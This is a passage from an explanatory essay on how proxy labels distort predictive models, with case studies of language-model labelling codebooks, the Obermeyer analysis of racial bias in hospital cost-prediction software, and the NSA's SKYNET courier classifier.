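Guerdan and colleagues found that participants often relaxed their standards for validity, while several had strict cut-offs for predictive performance. They think this is probably because performance is easy to reduce to a single number, whereas judging validity requires several kinds of evidence. In several projects, participants weakened their validity standards over successive revisions to make the target simpler or easier to predict, which Guerdan and colleagues call "standard erosion".

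A good accuracy score can also hide a problem. One participant built a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease in a general clinic, and it predicted test results well. But the patients who had test results were people who already looked sick to their doctors, while the clinic would use the model on everyone. Colleagues supported the project, but the participant could not find a solution and ended it. The participant later learned of a suitable statistical method that their machine-learning training had not covered.

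Predictability is still a reasonable requirement. Even a perfect measure of medical need is useless as a target if nobody can predict it from the data a hospital will have. Kidney disease is a complication of diabetes, so a model that predicts it could be useful if its builders call it a kidney model. But if they keep calling it a model of "health complications", a doctor might take a low score as reassurance about a patient's heart.

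The participants had practical reasons for their compromises. The leader of the coeliac project said that "you can't create data that don't exist". The researcher who switched to kidney function was demonstrating a new prediction method and would have worried more about the overlap if doctors were going to use the model. An analyst who used a complex statistical model to measure student "engagement" found that engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about new features. They more readily accepted a single outcome that they regarded as "hard data". These reasons are sensible for an individual project, but they are not evidence that the target measures what its name suggests.

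The maths-tutoring developer found a better compromise, because it could test its proxy against independent evidence. It wanted to know whether changes to its lessons helped weak readers, but only a small fraction of schools had supplied reading-test scores. It trained a model to estimate reading ability from how students worked through an early lesson, and checked the estimates against the scores it had. The developer admitted that both the estimates and the test scores were imperfect, and said that the use was not "high stakes", unlike university admissions.

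Guerdan and colleagues oppose requiring data scientists to settle on a target before they train any model, because working with the data can reveal both problems and better ideas. They suggest that teams instead set minimum standards for every criterion at the start, so that they don't unknowingly give up validity for accuracy. This would help only if teams can judge validity well enough to notice when it falls below the minimum.

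Fifteen interviews cannot establish how common these practices are. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, and many of the creative examples came from very experienced people. But the underlying problem also occurs outside these projects. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list "target-construct mismatch" among the recurring shortcomings of predictive optimization, their term for a type of algorithmic decision-making.

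### Labels written by language models

A team whose data has no suitable column to predict can create one by paying people to label cases, searching records for a keyword, or having a language model label the cases. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2026) examines the use of language models for labelling in social science, where researchers may need to label thousands of news articles. Traditionally, researchers wrote a codebook, which defines each category and tells human labellers how to apply it. Labellers would ask whether strikes counted as protests, or how many people a protest required, and the researchers had to decide.

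If a researcher gives a language model an article and the instruction "Classify as protest: yes/no", the model returns a plausible label based on whatever sense of "protest" it acquired in training. Halterman and Keith call this a "silent failure" because nothing alerts the researcher that the definition is incomplete. They point to published work in which researchers gave models category names with few or no definitions. They also cite a review of 103 papers on language models in social science, 88% of which recommended using the models to label data.

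A dictionary definition of protest, such as "a public manifestation of dissent", is of little help to researchers, who usually need a definition written for their own purpose. Existing definitions differ. In ACLED, a widely used dataset on political violence and protest, a protest has at least three participants, who meet in person and do not engage in violence. The codebook of ACE, a program for extracting information from text, counts riots as protests. An article about angry young people smashing shop windows describes a protest under ACE's definition but not under ACLED's. Neither definition is more accurate, since they serve different purposes.

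Halterman and Keith distinguish scoring errors, in which a labeller misapplies a complete definition, from conceptualization errors, in which the definition leaves out something that matters to the researcher. Suppose a researcher wants to count peaceful protests in a collection of 1,000 articles, of which 100 are about peaceful protests and 30 are about riots. If the codebook doesn't mention violence, a labeller who follows it perfectly may count 130 protests. Neither a better language model nor a comparison with human experts who use the same codebook will fix this error.

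Halterman and Keith tested the point with a simulation of how protests affect an outcome such as votes against the government. They used the equation

Z = β₀ + τD + β₁V + β₂X + ε

where Z is the outcome, D is 1 if a peaceful protest took place, V is 1 if a violent event did, X is another factor and ε is random noise. They set the effect of peaceful protest, τ, to 1 and the effect of violence, β₁, to −5. With a complete codebook, the expert label was D. With a codebook that did not mention violence, the label was "yes" if either D or V was 1, so it mixed events with opposite effects.

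Halterman and Keith then created 10,000 noisy labels to represent a language model's answers, used 1,000 expert labels to correct for its mistakes, and repeated this 250 times. The estimates centred on the true effect of 1 with the complete codebook, and a more accurate model made them more precise. The incomplete codebook biased the estimates however accurate the model was. The simulation used no real articles or language models, and the researchers chose the effect sizes. It shows that better labelling cannot correct a poor definition, but it doesn't measure how much poor definitions distort published research.

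Writing a fuller definition helps, but the model may not follow it. Halterman and Keith cite some evidence that a definition in the instructions does not always override the meaning a model learned in training. Very long codebooks can also reduce accuracy, because models perform worse on long inputs. When the model applies the learned meaning instead, nobody on the project chose or wrote down the working definition of "protest", whereas CarCorp's staff could explain why they had picked 500.

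For most projects, Halterman and Keith recommend spending a few weeks on the codebook, having an expert label a random sample by hand, and using that sample to correct the model's labels. They also suggest testing whether the codebook is complete enough by checking that two experts who work separately with only the codebook agree almost perfectly. This test can reveal vague wording, but it can miss a codebook that clearly defines the wrong category, because two experts following the same instructions could still agree perfectly.

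## What a model trained on a proxy learns

As the umbrella example showed, a model can predict its proxy perfectly and still be wrong about the construct. A few lines of algebra show why more data or a more powerful model doesn't help. They also show which labelling errors are harmless and which the model learns.

### Where training leads

Many models learn by minimising squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and labels. Suppose three patients have identical records but go on to cost $2,000, $3,000 and $10,000. A model has to give all three the same prediction, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average cost, $5,000.

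The same holds in general. Write f(X) for the model's prediction and E[Y|X] for the average label among cases with features X. The squared error then splits into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − E[Y|X])²] + E[(E[Y|X] − f(X))²]

The first term on the right measures how much the labels vary among cases with the same features, and no model can reduce it. The second term is zero only when f(X) equals E[Y|X], the average label for cases with those features. More data and more flexible models therefore bring the prediction closer to that average.

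The construct, Y\*, appears nowhere in this equation. To see what that costs, suppose Y and Y\* are in the same units and let U be the label error, Y − Y\*. Then:

E[Y|X] = E[Y\*|X] + E[U|X]

A perfectly trained model's estimate of the construct is still off by E[U|X], the average label error among cases with the same features. For a yes-or-no label coded as 1 or 0, E[Y|X] is the probability that the recorded label is yes, and the same argument applies.

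### Errors that average out and errors that stay

Some label errors cancel out. If billing clerks mistype amounts, but their errors average zero for every kind of patient, then E[U|X] is zero and the model still approaches the right average, though it needs more data. If the errors have a standard deviation of $1,000, their average over 100 similar patients will typically be about $100 away from zero, and over 10,000 patients about $10.

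An error that is the same for everyone may not matter, even though it doesn't cancel out. If a hospital adds $500 to every bill, every prediction rises by $500, and a programme that takes the top 3% of scores still takes the same patients.

A proxy's error becomes a problem when it depends on the features. Patients who live far from a hospital may skip appointments and so cost less than equally sick patients who live nearby. A model that has their addresses will learn to predict lower costs for distant patients, and anyone who reads its score as a measure of sickness will conclude that they are healthier than they are. Adding data from more patients who live far away makes the model's estimate of their costs more precise but doesn't correct this error.

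Yes-or-no labels behave in a similar way. Suppose doctors' records miss a share *a* of the people who have a disease and wrongly assign it to a share *b* of the people who don't. A model trained on those records approaches:

P(Y=1|X) = b + (1 − a − b) × P(Y\*=1|X)

If *a* and *b* are the same for everyone and add up to less than 1, patients with a higher chance of disease still get higher scores. The scores are wrong as probabilities, but developers can compensate by moving the cut-off.

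A single cut-off on the model's scores can't select patients by their actual chance of having a disease if diagnostic error rates differ between groups. Suppose two patients each have a 50% chance of having the disease. Doctors diagnose 90% of true cases in the first patient's group and 60% in the second's, and make no false diagnoses. If the features reveal each patient's group, the scores of a model trained on these diagnoses approach 45% and 30%, so a cut-off of 40% selects only the first patient.

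*Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) warns that a recorded diagnosis can reflect a clinician's judgement or a shortage of resources, so populations can have different labels even when their disease is the same. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats some measurement bias as inevitable and considers it most harmful when it biases the labels against a vulnerable group.

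### Two groups and one cut-off

In a hypothetical health system, Groups A and B have the same distribution of medical need. The system spends 1.0 per unit of need on people in Group A and 0.8 on people in Group B, perhaps because Group B has fewer clinics nearby. A model predicts everyone's spending perfectly, and anyone with predicted spending of 10 or more gets extra care.

| Need | Spending in Group A | Extra care? | Spending in Group B | Extra care? |
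|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.0 | No | 7.2 | No |
| 10 | 10.0 | Yes | 8.0 | No |
| 12 | 12.0 | Yes | 9.6 | No |
| 12.5 | 12.5 | Yes | 10.0 | Yes |

A member of Group A qualifies for extra care at a need of 10, and a member of Group B at 12.5. If each group has 1,000 people whose needs are spread evenly from 0 to 20, then 500 people in each group have a need of at least 10. All 500 in Group A get extra care, but only 375 in Group B do, so the miss rate for Group B is 25%.

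Coston describes the usual fairness check as comparing performance across sensitive groups. This check would detect no problem if it used spending as the ground truth. Lowering the cut-off to 8 would admit everyone in Group B with a need of 10, but also people in Group A with a need of 8.

A model that predicts spending less accurately could remove the 2.5-point gap in the need at which the groups qualify. Suppose the groups are the same size and the model can infer a person's need from the features but not their group. Its best prediction of spending is then 0.9 per unit of need, so everyone qualifies at a need of about 11.1. If the developers add a feature that reveals the group, such as past spending, the model predicts spending more accurately and the gap returns.

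The developers could instead correct the label by dividing Group B's spending by 0.8 before training. But estimating the 0.8 requires a measure of need other than spending.

### Sources of target variable bias

Guerdan and colleagues use "target variable bias" to cover systematic differences between the outcome people care about and the label that stands in for it. Their framework applies to models that inform human decisions by predicting an event, a rating or a fact. It is a causal diagram, in which arrows show what influences what. Besides X, Y and Y\*, the diagram includes the decision, D, which people and an algorithm may make together, and Z, the information people can use but the model cannot, such as a heart trace a doctor has just taken.

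The diagram helps developers work out which problems a task can have. *Outcome measurement error*, a systematic difference between Y\* and Y, can arise in any task, even one as simple as counting the objects in a picture. Intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding arise only when the decision affects the outcome or whether anyone observes it.

The framework also specifies what information developers may use in the measurement step and in the prediction step:

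Ŷ\* = F_m[X, Z_r, D, Y]

Ŷ = F_p[X, D]

Ŷ\* is the label the measurement step produces, and Z_r is information that developers have while building the model but the finished model will not have. Race can be an example, because the law may keep it out of the deployed system. Developers could therefore use group membership to correct Group B's spending and then train a model that never sees anyone's group.

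Guerdan and colleagues compare a label's reliability (how consistently it measures something) to statistical variance and its validity to statistical bias. This matches the algebra above, since enough data averages out inconsistency but not invalidity. They also list methods for correcting errors that depend only on the true answer and errors that depend on group, each with its own assumptions about the error.

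### Spending as a label for medical need

The best-known case of label bias is described in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published in *Science* in October 2019. They studied commercial software that American hospitals used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates.

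At the large academic hospital in the study, the software automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the data behind them and the patients' later health records, which outside researchers can rarely get for commercial software. Their main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured.

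The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending the following year. Its developers had excluded race from the features.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. A count of illnesses is also a proxy, and it misses conditions that no doctor has diagnosed, so the researchers also looked at measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar. These were also worse for Black patients. At a given score, their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher.

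Spending showed almost no such gap. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year, and care for White patients cost $4,995. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The software predicted its label about equally well for both groups, as in the two-group example.

Black patients cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, so a simple comparison of total spending would not have revealed the problem either. They also had more chronic illnesses, 1.90 on average against 1.20. Among patients with the same number of illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had fewer outpatient visits than White patients and nearly twice as many emergency visits.

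Obermeyer and colleagues could not tell from their data why less money went to Black patients than to equally sick White patients. They suggest that poverty makes it harder to travel to appointments or take time off work, and that doctors' biases and patients' distrust also play a part. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. The patients with Black doctors took up more preventive care.

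The study's most quoted figure comes from a simulation in which removing the bias raised the Black share of patients whom the software automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The simulation used patients' recorded illnesses, which a real model would have to predict, so a hospital should not expect to reach 46.5% by changing the label.

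### Changing only the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models to find out what a different label would do. They trained each in the same way on two-thirds of their data and tested it on the rest. The models predicted total cost, "avoidable" cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the number of chronic conditions that would flare up, respectively. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores, and how many of those patients were Black.

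| Label | Total cost | Avoidable cost | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the others. For example, the models trained on total cost and chronic conditions captured almost the same share of avoidable cost. But changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions raised the Black share of the highest-risk group from 14.1% to 26.7%. A developer who looked only at predictive performance would have had little reason to worry about the choice of label. The observed change is a better guide to the effect of relabelling than the simulated 46.5%, because the two models differed only in their label.

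The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company kept the features and the training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, an 84% reduction. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap. The test used a retrained model and existing records, so it doesn't show that any patient received better care.

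### The case for predicting cost

The software was Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group sold through its subsidiary Optum. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the company replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do".

The algorithm did predict costs accurately, and nobody in the dispute denied it. *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides about the study, describes its predictions as accurate for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues even call the choice of label "reasonable", since care management is partly meant to save money and the costliest patients might benefit most. The choice was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well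 they predicted cost.

Hospitals used the scores to choose patients for a programme aimed at complex health needs, and a model that predicts cost accurately can still be a poor way to make that choice. UnitedHealth's reply would have answered the criticism if hospitals had used the scores to plan next year's budget. Avoidable cost would be a better label than total cost even for a hospital that only wants to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that care management does not lower total spending. It mainly prevents the crises that put people in hospital, and it raises spending on primary care and help at home.

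Optum also called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The company said the cost model was only one of several inputs and that the most important was the doctor's expertise. Doctors did have a say, so the study could test how much difference they made. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

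Doctors could overrule the score for patients above the 55th percentile, but their decisions barely changed who got help. Below the 55th percentile, the software did not prompt a doctor to consider the patient. For those patients, low predicted spending was close to being the working definition of not needing the programme.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a label, because it is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. This is plausible if the check tests only whether cost rises with illness across all patients. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem with a fairly ordinary comparison of scores and illness, made separately for Black and White patients.

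### Label choice since 2019

Within days, New York's health and financial services regulators told UnitedHealth, in a letter quoted by the Star Tribune, to either show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. In 2020 the actuarial firm Milliman, which sells its own risk models, acknowledged that most risk-scoring algorithms predict cost rather than illness. It added that using past costs or procedures as features does not always improve predictions and can introduce bias.

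Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, report that care management programmes in Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, typically use scores that predict future cost or hospital use to choose patients.

American regulators have so far dealt mainly with how organisations use such tools. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, according to the federal health department (HHS, 2026). The department's 2024 rule under that law has a section on "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024), which covers paper flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated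 Patient Care*. The section applies to organisations that use a tool to support clinical decisions, though a hospital that buys a finished score may have had no part in choosing its label.

A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, and in June 2026 HHS announced that it would not enforce them. LeadingAge's *HHS no longer enforcing prohibition against gender identity discrimination* describes these as the provisions that widened the definition of sex discrimination, so the ruling probably doesn't change how the rule applies to racial bias in decision tools.

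The California Attorney General's *Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Law to AI in Healthcare* gives the example of a system that uses predictions from past insurance claims to decide who gets care. As a result, groups with a history of poor access lose services while groups with good access gain them.

Researchers have also looked for ways to compare labels before deploying a model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) proposes AEquity, a metric based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the metric differed by 0.47 between Black and White patients when the label was total cost, but the difference was not statistically significant when the label was active chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, the metric differed by race with every label, so a label that looks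 fair for high-risk patients may not be fair for lower-risk ones.

Sheth and colleagues question the aim of finding the sickest patients. Obermeyer and colleagues had noted that hospitals assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from care management. A comatose patient on a ventilator has enormous needs but can gain little from a nurse's phone calls, while someone who has just started taking insulin might gain a lot. If the goal is to benefit patients, need is also a proxy for benefit, and spending was a proxy for need.

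One study followed 9,266 Medicaid patients in Washington State, all from the 30% with the highest predicted risk of emergency visits or hospital stays. From September 2024, one group of clinics began ranking these patients by how much care management was likely to reduce such visits, while another group continued to rank them by risk. The staff who contacted patients did not know which ranking they were using. The clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer visits per 1,000 patient-months than expected from the change at the other clinics.

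This is promising but not conclusive. The clinics were not randomly assigned, and several of the researchers worked for Waymark, the company that ran the programme and earned money from reducing visits. The size of the effect is also a little puzzling. Staff engaged only 2,845 of the 9,266 patients, and the estimated reduction among them was 208.4 visits per 1,000 patient-months. Averaged over all the patients, that accounts for only about 64 of the 92.4. The rest could be due to chance or some other difference between the clinics.

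The new ranking still depended on recorded visits, because its developers trained it on changes in emergency and hospital use. It could only reorder patients whom the risk score had already placed in the top 30%, so a sick person who rarely went to hospital might never have been on the list.

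## The NSA's courier detector and its training labels

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the hospital software's scores with blood tests and diagnoses. Analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) had much less evidence in 2012, when they tried to identify mobile phones in Pakistan that al-Qaeda couriers used. They had seven phones that the agency attributed to couriers, and no list of people it had confirmed not to be couriers. Most of what the public knows about this work comes from the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a twenty-slide presentation that the whistleblower Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept (2015) published with a news report.

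Couriers mattered because they could lead to other people, as when the CIA found Osama bin Laden's hiding place by tracking a courier through his phone calls.

### Seven positives and a random sample

The analysts asked whether they could use "a handful of courier selectors" to find others that behaved similarly. A selector is an identifier the agency can search for, in this case a phone number or a SIM card's identity number. They searched about 55 million selectors seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They had the metadata, which record where a phone is and whom it contacts but not what anyone says. They looked for different people who used their phones in similar ways, rather than following calls outward from the known couriers.

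The NSA used the metadata to calculate 80 features describing each phone's movements and calls. One was the number of different cell sites a phone had used, which showed that the couriers travelled more than typical Pakistani phone users.

The seven positive examples came from elsewhere in the agency, and the analysts did not explain how anyone had established that these phones belonged to couriers. For negative examples, they drew phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a target. That assumption is fairly safe. If 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about two. But such a sample contains relatively few people who travel like couriers, such as lorry drivers and travelling merchants, and the model most needs to learn to reject these people.

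To test a detector, the analysts held out one courier, trained on the other six, checked how that courier scored, and repeated this for each of the seven. Their first detector averaged the known couriers' features and looked for phones close to that average. In early experiments, the false alarm rate and the miss rate were equal at between 10% and 20%. Performance was "much worse" when the non-targets were phones that had been seen in Pakistan, had never been seen outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, and did not belong to the US or its closest intelligence allies. The measured error therefore depended heavily on which people stood in for the innocent.

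The analysts then tried a random forest, which trains many decision trees on random portions of the data and combines their answers. At a cut-off that missed half the couriers, it flagged 0.18% of the random phones, compared with 20% for the better of two averaging detectors.

Half of the seven couriers is three or four. If the random forest found four, and the seven were a random sample of all couriers, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of all couriers it would find runs from about 18% to 90%. The seven were probably not a random sample, because the agency could only know about couriers who had already been exposed.

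Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made the best-known criticism of this test in Ars Technica in 2016. He said that there were very few "known terrorists" to learn from, and that if the NSA had trained and tested its model on the same records, its assessment was "completely bullshit", as Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* reported. He told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method, but that there was too little training data, the data were unrepresentative, and the validation was inadequate.

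Ball's criticism depends on whether the analysts tested the model on phones it had trained on. They held out each courier, so they measured the miss rate on phones the model had not seen, but they did not record whether they also held out the random phones. A random forest fits its training examples closely, so it tends to give low scores to phones it has learned to treat as harmless. If the analysts tested it on those same phones, the real false alarm rate would be higher than 0.18%.

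### A keyword and a travel pattern become the label

To get more positive examples, the analysts searched Anchory, a database of intelligence reports, for reports containing both the office code S2I11 and the word "courier". They extracted the phone numbers and kept the mobiles with "interesting" travel patterns in SmartTracker, a tool for examining phones' movements. They then trained the forest on these phones and the original seven.

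A phone number in a report that contains the word "courier" may belong to a courier, someone he called, the person who sent him, or a suspect whom the report's author had ruled out. A keyword search does not distinguish between them. Someone could have read each report and sorted the numbers by how it described their owners, but no such step appears in the slides.

The travel filter probably removed some mistakes, such as a relative of a courier who never left home. The analysts also had some reason to care about travel. A second NSA presentation, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), roughly outlines a courier's route "as described by the targets". But the filter selected training examples by the same kind of behaviour that the model used as input.

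The result can be written in the notation used earlier. Let K be 1 if a phone number appears in one of these reports, and T be 1 if the analysts found its travel interesting. For the added phones, the label is Y = K × T. If the features X capture the travel patterns the analysts looked at, then X determines T, and a model trained on these labels approaches:

P(Y=1|X) = T(X) × P(K=1|X)

A phone with dull travel has no chance of being labelled a courier's phone, even if its owner carries messages within a single town. For a phone with interesting travel, the chance of getting that label is the chance that its number appears in a report containing the word "courier", not the chance that its owner carries messages for al-Qaeda. Only the seven original phones had a label that did not depend on the search and the filter. The model was learning to find the category these labels defined, which Cheney-Lippold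 would write as 'courier', in single quotation marks.

With the extra labels, the false alarm rate at a 50% miss rate fell from 0.18% to 0.008%. The analysts did not record which couriers they used to measure the miss rate, and the meaning of the improvement depends on this. If they still tested only on the original seven, the added phones must have had something in common with them, which would be evidence for the new labels. If they also tested on phones from the reports, the model had partly learned to reproduce the filter that selected those phones.

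### Agreement with earlier suspicion

The analysts also ran their classifiers on all 55 million phones and counted how many of the highest-scoring ones were "tasked". According to The Intercept, this meant that the agency had already selected them for surveillance. The NSA slides give these results:

| Positive examples | Method | False alarm rate at 50% miss rate | Mean reciprocal rank | Tasked in top 500 | Tasked in top 100 |
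|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random ranking | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Seven couriers | Averaging, all features | 20% | 1/18,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Seven couriers | Averaging, outgoing features | 43% | 1/27,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Seven couriers | Random forest | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Seven couriers and phones from reports | Random forest | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

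Mean reciprocal rank is the average of one divided by each held-out courier's position in the ranking, so a courier in second place contributes 1/2 and one in hundredth place contributes 1/100. By this measure, the extra labels made the model slightly worse, though with so few couriers, a change in one phone's rank could account for the difference. The concluding slide pairs the second model's false alarm rate of 0.008% with the first model's mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10.

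The analysts called six tasked phones in the top 100 a "46x improvement" over chance, which would have put an average of about 0.13 there. They took the 21 in the top 500 as a sign that they were "on the right track". The excess over chance is too large to be luck, so the model had found some real similarity between these phones and others that interested the agency.

That similarity may have nothing to do with carrying messages. If the 0.13% figure is based on the same 55 million phones, the agency was already watching about 70,000 of them, and it is hard to believe that they all belonged to couriers. The part of the list that The Intercept could see included people supposedly linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's spy agency, and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist", and finding any of them counted as a success for the courier detector.

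Tasking reflects whom the agency suspected in the past. If its analysts had for years put people under surveillance because they travelled regularly between the tribal areas and Lahore, a model trained to find such travellers would often agree with those decisions, whether or not any of the travellers had ever carried a message. Tasking is also not independent of the labels, because the second model learned from phone numbers mentioned in the agency's own reports.

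The analysts may have counted some training phones among the 21, because they did not record whether they removed those phones first. The first model had only one hit in its top 100, which suggests that they did remove them, since a random forest normally gives very high scores to the positive examples it was trained on.

The remaining 479 phones in the top 500 were not tasked, and there was no way to tell from the check whether they belonged to couriers the agency had missed or to innocent people. The analysts treated tasked phones as confirmation and presented untasked ones as "discovered", so no phone on the list could count as a mistake. To find any mistakes, someone would have had to investigate a sample of the 479 by other means, such as informants, and no such investigation appears in the slides.

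### How many people a low error rate flags

The analysts were searching 55 million phones, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. A rate of 0.18% flags about 99,000 phones that do not belong to couriers, a figure that Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* and Nextgov both reported. A rate of 0.008% flags about 4,400.

Precision also depends on how many couriers there were, which nobody outside the agency knows and the agency may not have known either. If there were 1,000, a model that misses half would find 500. At the lower false alarm rate, it would flag about 4,900 phones in total, so about 10% of them would belong to couriers. The table repeats the calculation for other assumed numbers of couriers.

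| Assumed number of couriers | Couriers found | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

Most of the phones the model flagged would have belonged to couriers only if al-Qaeda's leaders had nearly 10,000 couriers in the region. The 0.008% false-alarm rate is uncertain, because it corresponds to only eight false alarms in a test on 100,000 phones. Given chance variation alone, the model could plausibly produce anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms across all 55 million phones.

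However, the slides contain no proposal to treat everyone above that cut-off as a courier. The analysts looked at the top 500 phones, about one in 110,000, and a stricter cut-off normally gives better precision. But a random sample of 100,000 phones would contain only about one from the top 500, so the test could not measure the error rate there. Couriers could have made up much more than 10% of the top 500, or almost none of it.

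### Ahmad Zaidan

On one slide, the analysts presented the highest-scoring selector that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. They thought it probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Beside his photograph and a watch-list number, they described him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and added that he "works for Al Jazeera".

Zaidan denied belonging to either organisation. He had interviewed bin Laden and other militant leaders and received several of bin Laden's taped messages for broadcast. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), he said a journalist's job is "to reach out to everybody", and pointed out that millions of people live in cities such as Faisalabad and Lahore. The press freedom group CPJ (2015) warned that treating a reporter's newsgathering as evidence of terrorism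 could deter such reporting in Pakistan, where journalists routinely interview militants.

The model gave Zaidan's phone a high score for behaving like the training examples, but it did not label him a member of al-Qaeda. As The Intercept noted, the watch-list number suggests that the government already had a file on him. The presentation contains no evidence for the membership claim. A viewer could easily take the score and the file as confirming each other, although neither showed that the other was right.

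Whether Zaidan's high score was an error depends on what the model was supposed to find. He was a sensible result if the aim was to find people whose movements might lead to al-Qaeda's leaders. In a letter of May 2010, bin Laden worried that someone might be tracking journalists without their knowledge, "especially Ahmad Zaydan of Al Jazeera". But if the model was meant to find al-Qaeda's own couriers, the public evidence suggests that Zaidan was a false alarm, because files from bin Laden's compound indicate that the group saw him as a journalist it felt comfortable dealing with.

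More phone data of the same kind might not distinguish a reporter from a courier who visits the same towns and makes similar calls. Zaidan's job could distinguish them, and it was on the slide, but the analysts still listed him as a member.

### What happened to the people on the list

The dispute over SKYNET has mostly been about drone strikes. The Ars Technica article suggested that the program might have led to the deaths of innocent people. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* summarises the article as saying that most of the 2,500 to 4,000 people killed by drones since 2004 had been classified as "extremists" and may have been innocent.

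Martin Robbins disputed this account in the Guardian. According to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, he questioned whether and how anyone had used SKYNET's output in choosing targets. The slides support his doubts, since they present an experiment with preliminary results, describe the work as far from finished, and do not mention a strike. Jim Treinen, of the security company ProtectWise, told SC Magazine that the algorithm was more likely to have an advisory role. He expected, or at least hoped, that human analysts would make the final decisions.

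The former NSA director Michael Hayden said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". That is good evidence that phone records contributed to some strikes, but it isn't evidence about SKYNET. According to Just Security's analysis, SKYNET is unlikely to have selected targets alone, and such tools were more likely one of several sources.

The second NSA presentation fits that description. It lists "courier machine learning models" alongside simpler searches, such as those for phones that only receive calls or whose owners often swap handsets, and it calls for a "human in the loop" to evaluate the travel reports. But the checks it describes use the same phone records. Analysts were to look for common routes, shared contacts, and other phones at the same place at the same time, then repeat the procedure with the phones they found. This review could catch a computing error or an obvious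 commuter, but it would not provide independent evidence that the owner was a courier unless the analysts also consulted sources that the presentation does not mention.

Zaidan sued, claiming that SKYNET had put him on a list of people whom the US government had authorised itself to kill. In June 2018 a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim (*Zaidan v. Trump*). She called the link between SKYNET and such a list "mere speculation", and noted that he had not alleged that anyone on the SKYNET list had been targeted in a strike. The court was deciding whether his complaint contained enough to proceed, so it did not examine how the agency had used the scores.

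The judge let his fellow plaintiff, Bilal Abdul Kareem, continue because Kareem had described five narrow escapes from air attacks in Syria. Ahl's *D.C. District Court Dismisses Journalist’s Drone Lawsuit* reports that Kareem's case ended too, after the government invoked the state secrets privilege.

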